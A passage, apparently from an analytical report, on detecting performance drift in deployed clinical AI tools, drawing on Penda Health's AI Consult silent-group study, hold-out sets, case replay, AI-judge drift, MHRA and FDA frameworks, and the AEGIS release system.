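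The Michigan method, by contrast, gives a committee familiar measures, but the preprint provides no rule for deciding when a change is large enough to act on. In a hospital with 1,000 patients and 100 alerts a month, chance alone would move an observed PPV of 20% by about 8 points in either direction. If the treatment's effect is uncertain by 10 points, the correction has its own uncertainty of about 8 points. Combined, these two sources of uncertainty give a margin of about 11 points around the corrected PPV of 50%, even if all the assumptions hold. This problem is not visible in a simulation with a million patients.

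A hospital could use a chart to signal that something has changed and the correction to estimate how much. The two methods share some assumptions, so they could agree and both be wrong. Withholding the model's output for randomly chosen patients would avoid most of these assumptions, but Ansari and colleagues consider that ethically difficult once clinicians rely on the tool.

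## A language-model assistant in Nairobi clinics, compared with clinicians who could not see it

Withholding a tool's output is easier before clinicians come to rely on it. In early 2025, Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, gave half of its clinicians access to an assistant called AI Consult and ran the same software in silent mode for the other half, who could not see its output. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compares the two groups. It reports a total of 39,849 visits, 106 clinicians and 15 clinics, although the visits listed for the two groups add up to 39,579.

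Whenever a clinician finishes part of the record, such as the history, test orders, diagnosis or prescription, AI Consult sends the record so far to GPT-4o, a large language model made by OpenAI. The model returns a colour-coded grade, a reason and a suggestion. Green means no concern, and yellow means a moderate concern that the clinician may open or ignore. Red means a safety-critical concern and opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though they can still leave the plan unchanged.

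### Red alerts that stay red

The model grades the record again after each change. Penda's managers tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which at least one part of the record had a red final grade. For clinicians who see the alerts, this is close to an override rate. But it depends on the final record, so a clinician can't lower it by removing an order and placing it again, as doctors in the Seoul emergency department did. Penda could also calculate the rate for clinicians who never saw an alert, because the software logged the grades it would have shown them.

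The rollout began on 30 January. During February, clinicians got used to the tool while Penda revised the model's instructions. At the end of the month, the left-in-red rate was only slightly lower among clinicians with access than in the silent group. Penda's reviewers found the red alerts generally sound, which suggested that clinicians were ignoring good advice.

Part of the cause was technical. Staff who watched consultations found that the software had slowed down as more clinicians used it, so advice often came too late. Penda cut the average response time to under three seconds. From March it also pushed for greater use through peer coaching, and managers showed each clinician with access their left-in-red rate and how they ranked among their peers.

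The table also gives the share of visits that started in red, meaning the first grade for at least one part of the record was red.

| | With access | Silent group |
|---|---|---|
| Left in red, at the start | 35–40% | 35–40% |
| Left in red, after the push | 20% | 40% |
| Started in red, at the start | 45% | 45–50% |
| Started in red, at the end | 35% | 45–50% |

### What the silent group rules out

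On their own, the figures for clinicians with access would show that the left-in-red rate had roughly halved, but not why. Patients might have come with simpler problems in March than in February, or Penda's new instructions might have made the model less likely to give red ratings. Either change should have lowered the rate in the silent group too, because both groups worked in the same clinics and the same model graded their records. The silent group's rate stayed at about 40%, so the cause has to be something that only the clinicians with access experienced, such as the alerts, their faster delivery or the coaching.

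A simple subtraction estimates the size of the effect:

effect of access = change with access − change in the silent group

If both groups started at 37.5%, the left-in-red rate fell by 17.5 points with access to the assistant and rose by 2.5 points without it, so the effect is −20 points. For visits that started in red, the effect is about −10 points.

The fall in visits that started in red suggests that clinicians learned from the alerts, because the first grade reflects their work before the model has commented on that part of the record. An alert about the history could still have improved the diagnosis later in the visit, but Korom and colleagues found a similar fall in red grades for the history alone.

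By the end of the study, 35% of visits with access started in red and 20% stayed there, a net fall of 15 percentage points during the visit. The silent group's red rate fell by 5 to 10 points without anyone seeing an alert, presumably because clinicians completed their notes or changed their minds. About 12 points of the final 20-point gap between the groups were therefore present at the first grade, and about 8 came from what clinicians did afterwards. A hospital that credited the tool with every red alert that later disappeared would include corrections that clinicians make anyway.

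The subtraction is valid only if a change in the patients or the model would affect both groups equally, and it may not. By the end, the median note was about 600 characters long among clinicians with access and 490 among those without. If a new version of the model graded detailed notes more leniently, the rate would fall further among clinicians with access, and the team would mistake part of that fall for learning.

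Clinicians in the silent group also couldn't respond to the alerts, so their responses couldn't affect the alert rate. The group's steady rate is evidence against a large change in how often the model raised red alerts over those eleven weeks. As with Michigan's sepsis alerts, a steady rate is not evidence that the alerts were right.

To judge the model's accuracy, Korom and colleagues asked 108 physicians to rate a random sample of 5,666 visits. The physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits whose final treatment grade was red, 54% of those with yellow and 34% of those with green. For test orders, all three rates were between 29% and 33%, so the grade was almost useless for predicting whether the physicians would find an error. These figures pool both groups. Repeating the comparison monthly in the silent group alone would track the model's accuracy better, because clinicians with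 access change which visits stay red.

### Better care or better notes

The physicians did not know which group a visit came from. From March onwards, they found treatment errors in about 50% of visits where clinicians had access to the assistant and 57% of visits where they did not, a relative reduction of 13%. Diagnostic errors were 16% less common with access. In February, the reductions had been only 4% and 6%, small enough to be due to chance. The benefit grew when clinicians began to act on the alerts, as expected if acting on them improved care.

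But the physicians saw only the written record. Missing vital signs trigger a red alert, so clinicians may start measuring them, or may only start writing down measurements they were already taking. Managers also ranked clinicians by their left-in-red rate, which gave clinicians another reason to write notes that would clear the alerts. *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (2025) raises a similar doubt about eye care. Busy clinicians often record only the next step, and when an AI shows them a full plan, they may add things they already intended to do.

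Two of the Penda results fit this explanation. The largest reduction, 32%, was in errors of history-taking, where much depends on what the clinician writes down. The reduction in treatment errors was 13% when physicians rated the visits, but 19% and 22% when language models did. Korom and colleagues suggest that this difference may reflect Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. Clinicians with access had spent weeks writing notes for a language model to grade.

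Some changes clearly affected care, not just the notes. In one example, a red alert led a clinician to cancel an antibiotic for a toddler with diarrhoea, because the stool test had found no parasites. A clinic can look for such changes in data that don't depend on how notes are worded, such as records of drugs dispensed and laboratory tests run.

Patients' outcomes would be the best evidence, but serious outcomes are rare in primary care. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians could see the assistant said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of patients whose clinicians could not. That difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients had no follow-up data. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues later ran a randomised trial at Penda with 9,691 patients and 103 clinicians, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*.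 According to ReachMD, a medical education site, treatment failed in 2.2% of visits with the tool and 2.0% without it.

WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) instead reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. A statistical adjustment might explain the discrepancy, but the unadjusted rates point in the opposite direction. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors, told the broadcaster that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. A clinic network would therefore need a long time to detect drift from patient outcomes.

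A low left-in-red rate can also be a bad sign, because a clinician who follows bad advice from AI Consult may well turn a red grade green. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) describes a study of a language-model assistant in sixteen Kenyan clinics, where 7.8% of visits included a harmful recommendation. Clinicians adopted the harmful advice at least partly in 59% of those cases, although follow-up found no patient harmed as a result.

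### How comparable the groups were

The two groups worked side by side, and one clinician with access described a "ripple effect on non users of AI". The silent group's notes grew longer, from a median of about 400 characters to 490. If its clinicians picked up good habits from colleagues, the comparison understates the tool's effect. The later trial may have had a similar problem, because it began four days after the first study ended and some of its control clinicians may have already used the tool.

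Penda randomised clinicians rather than patients. This keeps clinicians who have learned from the alerts out of the silent group, but it leaves far fewer independent units than visits. If 5% of the variation in a measure comes from differences between clinicians, 39,579 visits spread over 106 clinicians carry about as much information as 2,000 independent visits. A 20-point gap would still be easy to detect with that many. Statistical models that allowed for differences between clinicians estimated similar reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors.

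The groups were also somewhat unbalanced by chance. Clinics in Nairobi's Thika Road corridor accounted for 43% of visits with access and 34% of silent visits. The imbalance matters less for changes over time than for a single comparison, because a stable difference between clinics cancels out in the subtraction.

OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and reporting, and selected the physicians who rated the visits. Several authors work at OpenAI, and most of the others work for Penda. The researchers published their analysis code but not the patient data, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis. In the later trial, a separate panel of six Kenyan family physicians also judged that diagnoses and treatment plans were better with the tool, which makes that result more credible.

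### Withholding outputs from a random share of patients

A hospital can keep a comparison group after a rollout by continuing to withhold the model's output for some patients. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, call these patients a hold-out set. The model runs in silent mode for them, and they can receive any treatment that other patients can.

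Suppose the hospital from the earlier example, whose alerts have a true PPV of 50%, withholds them from a random 10% of patients.

| | PPV where clinicians see alerts | PPV in the hold-out set |
|---|---|---|
| At first | 20% | 50% |
| Strained staff prevent fewer events | 40% | 50% |
| Same strain, and the model's true PPV has halved | 20% | 25% |

The hold-out set shows the drift that treatment hides in the other column, without the statistical correction that the Michigan method needs. The difference between the two columns is also the benefit of the alerts, which falls from 30 prevented events per 100 alerts to 10 and then 5. Chislett and colleagues want hold-out sets mainly for retraining, because the alerts have not changed the outcomes of patients in the hold-out set.

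A fall in the hold-out set's PPV could still come from changes in patients, test ordering or ordinary care. Clinicians may also apply what they have learned from other patients' alerts to hold-out patients. At Penda, clinicians with access to the assistant made fewer of the mistakes that trigger a first red grade, and they would presumably also have made fewer with any patient whose alerts Penda had withheld.

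The hold-out set also contains few alerts. If the hospital has 1,000 patients and 100 alerts a month, about 10 of those alerts fall in the hold-out set, so it would take ten months to measure a PPV of 50% to within 10 points.

Chislett and colleagues compare three ways of choosing the patients. A simple random sample represents the population best. Choosing whole hospitals or areas at random gives every patient in one place the same standard of care, but creates what they call postcode lotteries. Asking for volunteers respects patients' choices, but those who agree are unlikely to be typical, and a model retrained on their data may serve everyone else worse.

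The ethical case for a hold-out set is that without one, nobody can check or safely update the model, and its scores will eventually mislead clinicians about all its patients. Chislett and colleagues argue that the harm from inaccurate scores can keep growing, whereas the harm from a hold-out set is limited. They add that UK hospitals often don't record which treatments a score prompted, so it may not be possible to use a statistical correction instead.

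One argument against withholding a score is that a doctor who could see a reasonably accurate score has a duty to consider it, and withholding it serves people other than the patient. Patients also lose information they might have used to make a decision, usually without their consent. UK law does not necessarily require consent to train a model on health records, but Chislett and colleagues think consent may be ethically necessary to withhold a score. Asking for consent would bias the sample. They doubt that even consent would be enough where the lack of treatment could seriously harm someone.

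A death in Penda's study illustrates this objection. A young adult in the silent group died after a visit for chest pain with a fast heart rate. The software had logged several red alerts recommending a closer examination of the heart and lungs, and the reviewers thought the alerts might have prevented the lapse if the clinician had seen and followed them. An infant in the group with access also died after red alerts recommending oxygen, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them.

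The ethics committee did not require extra consent for the Penda study, because patients in the silent group received the same care they would have had without the study. That argument is strong when a tool is new and its benefits are unproven, but it weakens once the tool becomes part of normal care. By the physicians' ratings, withholding the assistant from 1,000 visits would leave about 72 treatment errors that access would have prevented. However, neither Penda study found a significant difference in patients' outcomes.

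A small, temporary hold-out set seems defensible while that uncertainty lasts, if it is large enough to detect the smallest change that would matter. The hospital could also show the most urgent alerts to everyone, but the hold-out set could not then be used to measure the model's accuracy on the patients in greatest danger.

### Replaying stored cases

A silent group, in which clinicians can't see the tool's output, can't separate a change in the patients from a change in the model, because both affect the output. To separate them, a team can save the exact inputs from, say, 500 past visits and run them through the tool again each month. The patients stay the same, and no clinician edits the records. If the saved inputs give different outputs, then the model, its instructions or its settings have changed.

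A language model may grade the same record differently from one run to the next. The team should therefore run the stored visits several times at the start, to learn how much the grades vary when nothing has changed. Combined with a silent group, replay gives each kind of change its own pattern:

| What changed | Rate with access | Rate in silent group | Replayed visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| How clinicians respond to alerts | Changes | Steady | Steady |
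| Patients, or how all clinicians keep records | Changes | Changes | Steady |
| The model or its instructions | Changes | Changes | Change |

Replay matters most when a vendor replaces the language model. Penda designed AI Consult to run on any general-purpose model, so that it could switch to a better or cheaper one. Clinicians might see the same screen after a switch, but a different model would be grading their records. In *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) similarly point out that when a vendor updates a model that grades other AI systems, the result is a new version even if the product name stays the same. A hospital has a locked model only if it can keep the version it uses from changing.

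Suppose the old version grades 200 of the 500 stored visits red and the new version grades 150 red. In the clinics, the silent group's rate would fall from 40% to about 30%, and the rate with access might fall from 20% to 15%. Managers could believe that clinicians had improved by a quarter when they were working exactly as before. If experts labelled the stored visits in advance, the team could also check whether the 50 missing red grades were false alarms or real errors.

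Stored cases only show how the system behaves on past patients. If a new disease arrives, a set from the year before contains no cases of it, and the model could pass every replay while missing the disease in the clinic. Labels can also become outdated when treatment guidelines change. And if a team keeps adjusting the instructions until the model handles the stored visits correctly, good results on those visits are no longer strong evidence of how it will perform on others.

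The records in the set also reflect the habits of the clinicians who wrote them. Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, expect users to keep changing how they phrase requests as they gain experience with a model.

Faults can also arise before the data reach the model. After 9 April 2025, the Penda study's data lacked the field for the patient's main complaint. If a similar gap affected the live tool, replaying complete records from February would not reveal it. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore recommend combining fixed cases with clinicians' review of fresh ones.

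### When the evaluator changes too

Reviewing fresh cases takes a lot of expert time. Penda's clinics see more than 1,000 patients a day, and 108 physicians rated only 5,666 visits for the whole study. Many teams therefore use an AI judge, a model that grades another AI system's output against written criteria. Korom and colleagues found that, on a five-point scale, GPT-4.1's ratings of history-taking were within one point of a physician's 87% of the time, while two physicians' ratings were that close to each other 78% of the time.

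A judge can drift too, so a fall in its scores could mean either that the clinical system has got worse or that the judge has become stricter. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit of software that writes clinical notes, in which changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9% to 79%.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) applies the replay idea to the judge. The team keeps a fixed set of cases that people have already scored, and has the current judge score one of them at regular intervals. Changes in the clinical system can't affect these cases, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores shifts, the judge has changed. One alarm monitors that gap and another monitors the scores on live cases. The team attributes a change to the judge if the alarm on the gap goes off before the alarm on live cases or within a set period after it, and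 to the system if only the alarm on live cases goes off.

In Li's tests, the method detected a switch to a new version of the judge in all 60 runs and never attributed the change to the system. When stricter instructions changed the judge's scores, the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs. A common alternative, which repeats an ordinary significance test after every new observation, raised false alarms in 75% of runs where nothing had changed. The tests used chatbot answers and text summaries, not clinical records.

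When both alarms go off close together, the rule always attributes the change to the judge, so it would miss a system that got worse in the same week. This could easily happen in a hospital if one vendor supplies the models for both the system and the judge and updates them together.

Fixed cases also can't show whether the judge is reliable on today's patients. To check this, Abou Mrad and colleagues propose having clinicians review a random sample of live cases without seeing the judge's verdicts, and using a CUSUM chart to track how often the clinicians and the judge disagree. An alarm would not identify the cause, because disagreement can rise when the judge, the clinical system or the mix of cases changes. The proposal is untested, and Abou Mrad and colleagues acknowledge that several of their claims, including those about separating judge drift from system drift, rest mainly on preprints.

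The random sample has to include outputs that the judge passed. In one study the paper cites, judges could barely distinguish a complete clinical note from the same note with a fact removed. A judge that misses all 5 unsafe notes in a set of 100 and wrongly flags 5 safe ones still agrees with clinicians on the other 90.

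## What regulators expect after a device is approved

Medical device regulators decide what a manufacturer has to do after approval, though a clinic network can choose for itself to keep a silent group or replay stored cases. The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) hosted a group of regulators, clinicians, data scientists and industry representatives to work out when drift amounts to a significant change. Rotalinti and colleagues published the group's consensus in April 2026.

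### The UK group's framework

The group divides drift into changes in the inputs, changes in how often the outcome occurs, and changes in the relation between inputs and outcome. It then lists causes that a hospital might recognise.

| Kind of drift | Causes the group lists |
|---|---|
| Covariate drift | Changes in the population, in measurement, in which patients enter the data, in how inputs relate to each other, or in something nobody recorded |
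| Target drift | The outcome becomes more or less common, or staff apply its definition differently |
| Concept drift | New diagnostic guidelines, a new coding system, a different alert threshold, or inconsistent labelling |

The group's list has no separate entry for clinicians' behaviour. Some of it fits under patient selection or labelling, but overrides do not fit under any entry. The group discusses treatment prompted by the model only in a separate passage on sepsis, where it says that early treatment may change patients' physiology, clinicians' ordering and the link between inputs and labels all at once. It counts the change in ordering as target drift, but for a model that takes orders as inputs, such as Epic's first sepsis model, this would be covariate drift.

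The group assesses the risk from drift by its speed, size, cause and impact. Gradual drift might take five to ten years, and abrupt drift days or weeks. Size could be measured by the fall in AUROC, the increase in calibration error, or the number of patients whose treatment would change. Manufacturers should set a warning threshold and a higher action threshold in advance, but the group gives no figures because the acceptable risk depends on the device. For example, more false positives are acceptable in a screening tool than missed cases in a triage tool.

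The impact of drift can be legal as well as clinical. If drift makes a model less accurate for one ethnic group, for example, its use may breach UK data protection or equality law even when the average patient is no worse off.

A sudden, large drift in a triage system may justify suspending it, while a slow, small drift in a screening tool may need only closer monitoring and a planned recalibration. By this standard, Michigan was right to pause its sepsis alerts in April 2020, before it knew why they had increased.

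### One alarm with two possible causes

The framework is harder to use when the remedy depends on the cause. Suppose a model alerts doctors to a possible blood clot in the lung. A doctor who follows the alert orders a scan, and a clot is recorded only if a scan finds it. Over three months, the share of alerts that doctors override rises from 40% to 50%, and the share with a confirmed clot falls from 40% to 30%.

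| Per 1,000 alerts | Before | After, if the model got worse | After, if doctors scan fewer patients with clots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a clot | 500 | 375 | 500 |
| Clots found by a scan | 400 | 300 | 300 |
| Scans that find no clot | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Override rate | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| Recorded PPV | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Clots missed after an override | 100 | 75 | 200 |

In the middle column, obvious false alarms have replaced 125 of the true alerts, and doctors override all of them. In the last column, the model is as accurate as before, but doctors now scan only 60% of the patients with clots, down from 80%.

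Rotalinti and colleagues recommend a diagnosis in three stages. The team first checks whether performance has fallen. In both cases, the recorded PPV is down by 10 points. The team then looks for changes in the patients or in measurement. A change in the inputs would make model drift more likely but wouldn't prove it, because inputs can change harmlessly while doctors tire of the alerts. Finally, the team reviews how cases get their labels. In both cases, it would find that doctors now scan 500 patients per 1,000 alerts instead of 600.

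The risk assessment has the same problem. The drift has the same speed and size in both cases, but the team can't assess its impact without knowing the cause, since doctors miss 200 clots in one case and 75 in the other. To tell the cases apart, the team needs to know what share of the overridden patients had clots. That share would be 15% if the model got worse and 40% if the doctors changed, so a random sample of 100 overrides would probably be enough. Reading the patients' later records would be easier than scanning them, but it would miss clots that nobody diagnosed.

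The group says that its stages help a team rank likely causes rather than prove one, and that dividing a loss of performance between several causes remains an open problem. It also says that a sudden, large drift caused by a new policy or guideline would probably trigger a model update whatever the root cause. This is more worrying, because the records in the last column wrongly show 200 patients with clots as having none, and a model retrained on those records would learn to stop alerting on patients like them.

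Rotalinti and colleagues note that emerging guidance makes the manufacturer mainly responsible for monitoring. But the hospital holds the records of overrides and scans, so a manufacturer that receives only the model's inputs and recorded outcomes could not tell model drift from changes in user behaviour.

UK rules may soon become stricter. In September 2026 the MHRA published an independent commission's recommendations in *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare*. According to Eastern Eye's *Can rules built for stethoscopes and plasters keep up*, the 44 proposals include continuous monitoring after approval, the power to withdraw approval from products that stop working, and penalties for developers.

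Farhad Abtahi, a researcher at Sweden's Karolinska Institutet, told the Greek news outlet Newsbeast that most AI medical devices are locked after approval. Lawrence Tallon, the MHRA's chief executive, was therefore describing only some AI products when he explained the need for change by saying "they learn, they adapt, they drift".

### What the FDA has asked and what it allows

In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the FDA asked manufacturers, hospitals and others how they measure AI devices in real use, with comments due by 1 December 2025. The FDA attributes drift to changes in clinical practice, patients, data and infrastructure, and says user behaviour and workflow may also affect how a system behaves.

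In its request for public comment, the FDA asked how patterns of use and users' interactions influence a device's performance over time. It also asked which design features and training keep use safe as systems evolve, what should trigger a closer evaluation, and how to balance expert review against automated monitoring. It did not ask how to tell a change in users from a change in the model, though respondents could have raised it. The document states that it is neither draft nor final guidance, so it creates no duties.

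The FDA was most interested in methods already working at scale in clinical settings and backed by real-world evidence. That is reasonable for a regulator, but it would exclude most methods designed to handle clinicians' responses. For example, Feng and colleagues tested their control chart on old surgical records, and Ansari and colleagues tested their correction in simulations.

In August 2025 the FDA issued final guidance on predetermined change control plans, summarised in *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026). In such a plan, the manufacturer describes in advance which changes it may make to a model, how it will develop and test them, and what their effects and risks could be. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each. The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for changes that the manufacturer documented beforehand.

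A manufacturer that needs new clearance for every update has a reason to leave a drifting model alone. Pre-approved update plans remove that reason, but they cover only changes to the device. If doctors have stopped following good alerts, the remedy may be training, staffing or a different display, and the manufacturer could retrain the model instead because the plan makes that easier.

Reports of harm are a poor substitute for monitoring. Babic and others analysed 943 adverse events reported to the FDA for 823 AI devices between 2010 and 2023 (cited by Afdideh and colleagues). A gradual loss of accuracy is not in itself an adverse event, so it never enters the FDA's database of these reports. A missed clot might be reported, but a single report can't show that misses have doubled.

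### How much monitoring happens

The available surveys suggest that monitoring is rare, although they measure different things. The 9% that Dolin and colleagues cite is the share of tools with a surveillance plan. The share actually monitored may differ, because a hospital may monitor a tool whose maker has no plan, and a maker may never carry out its plan.

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all of the projects had involved clinicians in development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the tool after launch. Yesil's article does not identify the review, and it assumes that oversight was absent because it was not reported. Studies often end soon after launch, so these may not have covered later years. The finding still matters because clinicians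 can report changes in their own practice that performance data don't show. A commentary, *Physician Oversight of AI Medical Devices*, calls systematic user feedback essential for the same kind of monitoring.

Many devices also lack good evidence from the start. Lunde (2026) reports in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* that only 34 of the devices (2.5%) were linked to a registered prospective trial. Without a study in live use, a hospital may have no early record of how often clinicians followed the device's advice, and so no baseline for later override rates.

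In Europe it can be hard even to find out which products use AI. Newsbeast describes a 2026 study of 1,546 software entries in the EU's device database. The researchers found documented AI functions in 386 of the products, but could identify only 28 from the database alone.

### AEGIS: release rules and a separate alarm

Afdideh and colleagues at the Karolinska Institutet designed AEGIS to turn regulators' general demands into rules that software can apply. *npj Digital Medicine* published the study on 13 October 2026, according to Newsbeast. The details below come from the March 2026 preprint.

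Each time new data arrive, AEGIS retrains the model and answers two questions separately: whether the new version is fit for release, and whether the version already in use is still safe. For the first, it tests the new version on a "golden" dataset that never changes and never enters training. For the second, it tests the current version on the newly arrived data. In the sepsis example, it applies these release rules in order:

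- **Reject** if sensitivity is below 0.65.
- **Clinical review** if sensitivity is below 0.66, specificity is below 0.60, or sensitivity is more than 0.015 below that of the first approved version.
- **Conditional approval**, with closer monitoring, if between 30% and 70% of 34 inputs have shifted or there are concerns about fairness or explainability.
- **Approve** otherwise.

The alarm goes off if the current version's sensitivity on the new data is below 0.65 or clearly below its golden-set result, or if more than 90% of the inputs have shifted. These rules leave a gap, because a shift in 80% of the inputs triggers neither conditional approval nor, by itself, the alarm.

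The researchers tested the system on public intensive care records from 20,336 patients at one hospital, 4,067 of whom made up the golden set. For later rounds, they chose or altered data to produce each kind of decision.

| Round | New data | Sensitivity on golden set | Decision | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Ordinary records | 0.723–0.753 | Approve | No |
| 6 | Half from a second hospital | 0.809 | Conditional approval | No |
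| 7 | Ordinary records | 0.702 | Clinical review | No |
| 8 | 100 records with extreme values | 0.697 | Approve | Yes |
| 9 | Ordinary records | 0.824 | Approve | No |
| 10 | 25,000 corrupted records | 0.428 | Reject | Yes |

Round 8 seems to break the system's own rules. Sensitivity was 0.697, down 0.026 from the first approved version's 0.723, and the tolerance is 0.015. A smaller drop in round 7 led to clinical review. Afdideh and colleagues present round 8 as evidence that a new version can be ready for release while the old one is at risk, but under their stated rules a clinician should have reviewed it first.

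Round 9 matters more for users because the model wrongly flagged 14.4% of patients without sepsis, up from 6.7% in the first version. Sensitivity rose, but specificity fell from 0.933 to 0.856. At the first training set's sepsis prevalence of 8.8%, PPV would fall from about 51% to 36%. AEGIS approved this version because specificity was still above 0.60. On a ward, this approved update would probably lead clinicians to override more alerts.

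AEGIS would not record that response, because its decisions use performance measures, shifts in the inputs, and checks on fairness and explainability, but no data on overrides, treatments or test orders. In the lung clot example, a PPV alarm would go off in both cases. The golden set would offer some protection afterwards if its labels came from thorough scanning. A model retrained on the incomplete records would miss more of the golden set's clots, and AEGIS could reject it.

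Testing against a fixed set can also block a useful update. In a second test, AEGIS managed a model that outlines brain tumours on MRI scans, using a golden set of 200 scans taken after treatment. When the researchers began adding scans from before surgery, the model's overlap with expert outlines on incoming scans rose as high as 0.931 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the golden set it fell from 0.742 to between 0.698 and 0.723, and AEGIS rejected the last five versions. Rejecting them protects patients like those in the golden set, but would be the wrong choice for a hospital that now scans mostly new patients. The decline might be partly chance. Afdideh and colleagues recommend confidence intervals for samples under about 500, but here they compared the averages directly.

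They say that both tests demonstrate the rules but do not validate them clinically, and that future tests should use documented cases of real drift. Newsbeast notes that manufacturers and regulators still make the decisions that AEGIS supports.

### Tests with known error rates, and their cost

AEGIS can use simple cut-offs, which guarantee no particular false-alarm rate. Dolin and colleagues argue that monitoring should consist of statistical tests with known error rates. They limit the proposal to predictive models, so it does not cover language-model assistants like the one in Nairobi.

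Dolin and colleagues' procedure begins with tests for a change in the data. If one is significant, the team tests whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance it set on clinical grounds. If it has, the team looks for the patients most affected, collects labels for them and recalibrates the model. Testing the inputs first saves expert time, but the test for a change in the relation between inputs and outcome still needs labels. Dolin and colleagues list the shortage of labels as an unsolved problem at every stage. Their suggestions include choosing the most informative cases for experts to label and checking results as they arrive, so that a team can stop early.

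Small hospitals would struggle to collect and label enough alerts. Suppose a model's true PPV falls from 50% to 37.5%, as in the middle column of the clot example. To have an 80% chance of detecting that PPV has fallen at all, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a team needs about 190 expert-labelled alerts from each period. To show that the fall exceeds a tolerance of 5 points, it needs about 530 from each. A hospital with 20 alerts a month would take more than two years to collect 530, and labelling them at ten minutes each would take an expert 88 hours.

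A small hospital could accept a weaker test, or the manufacturer could pay for labels and pool them across sites. Pooling works well for detecting faults in the model itself, which should appear wherever hospitals use the same version. It works less well for changes in users, because one hospital's new order set or tired night shift would barely change the pooled average. To detect those changes, the hospital would still need to compare its own override and treatment rates with those of other sites, which requires no expert labels.

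The guarantee on error rates accounts only for random variation, so it does not help a hospital tell a change in the model from a change in its doctors' behaviour.
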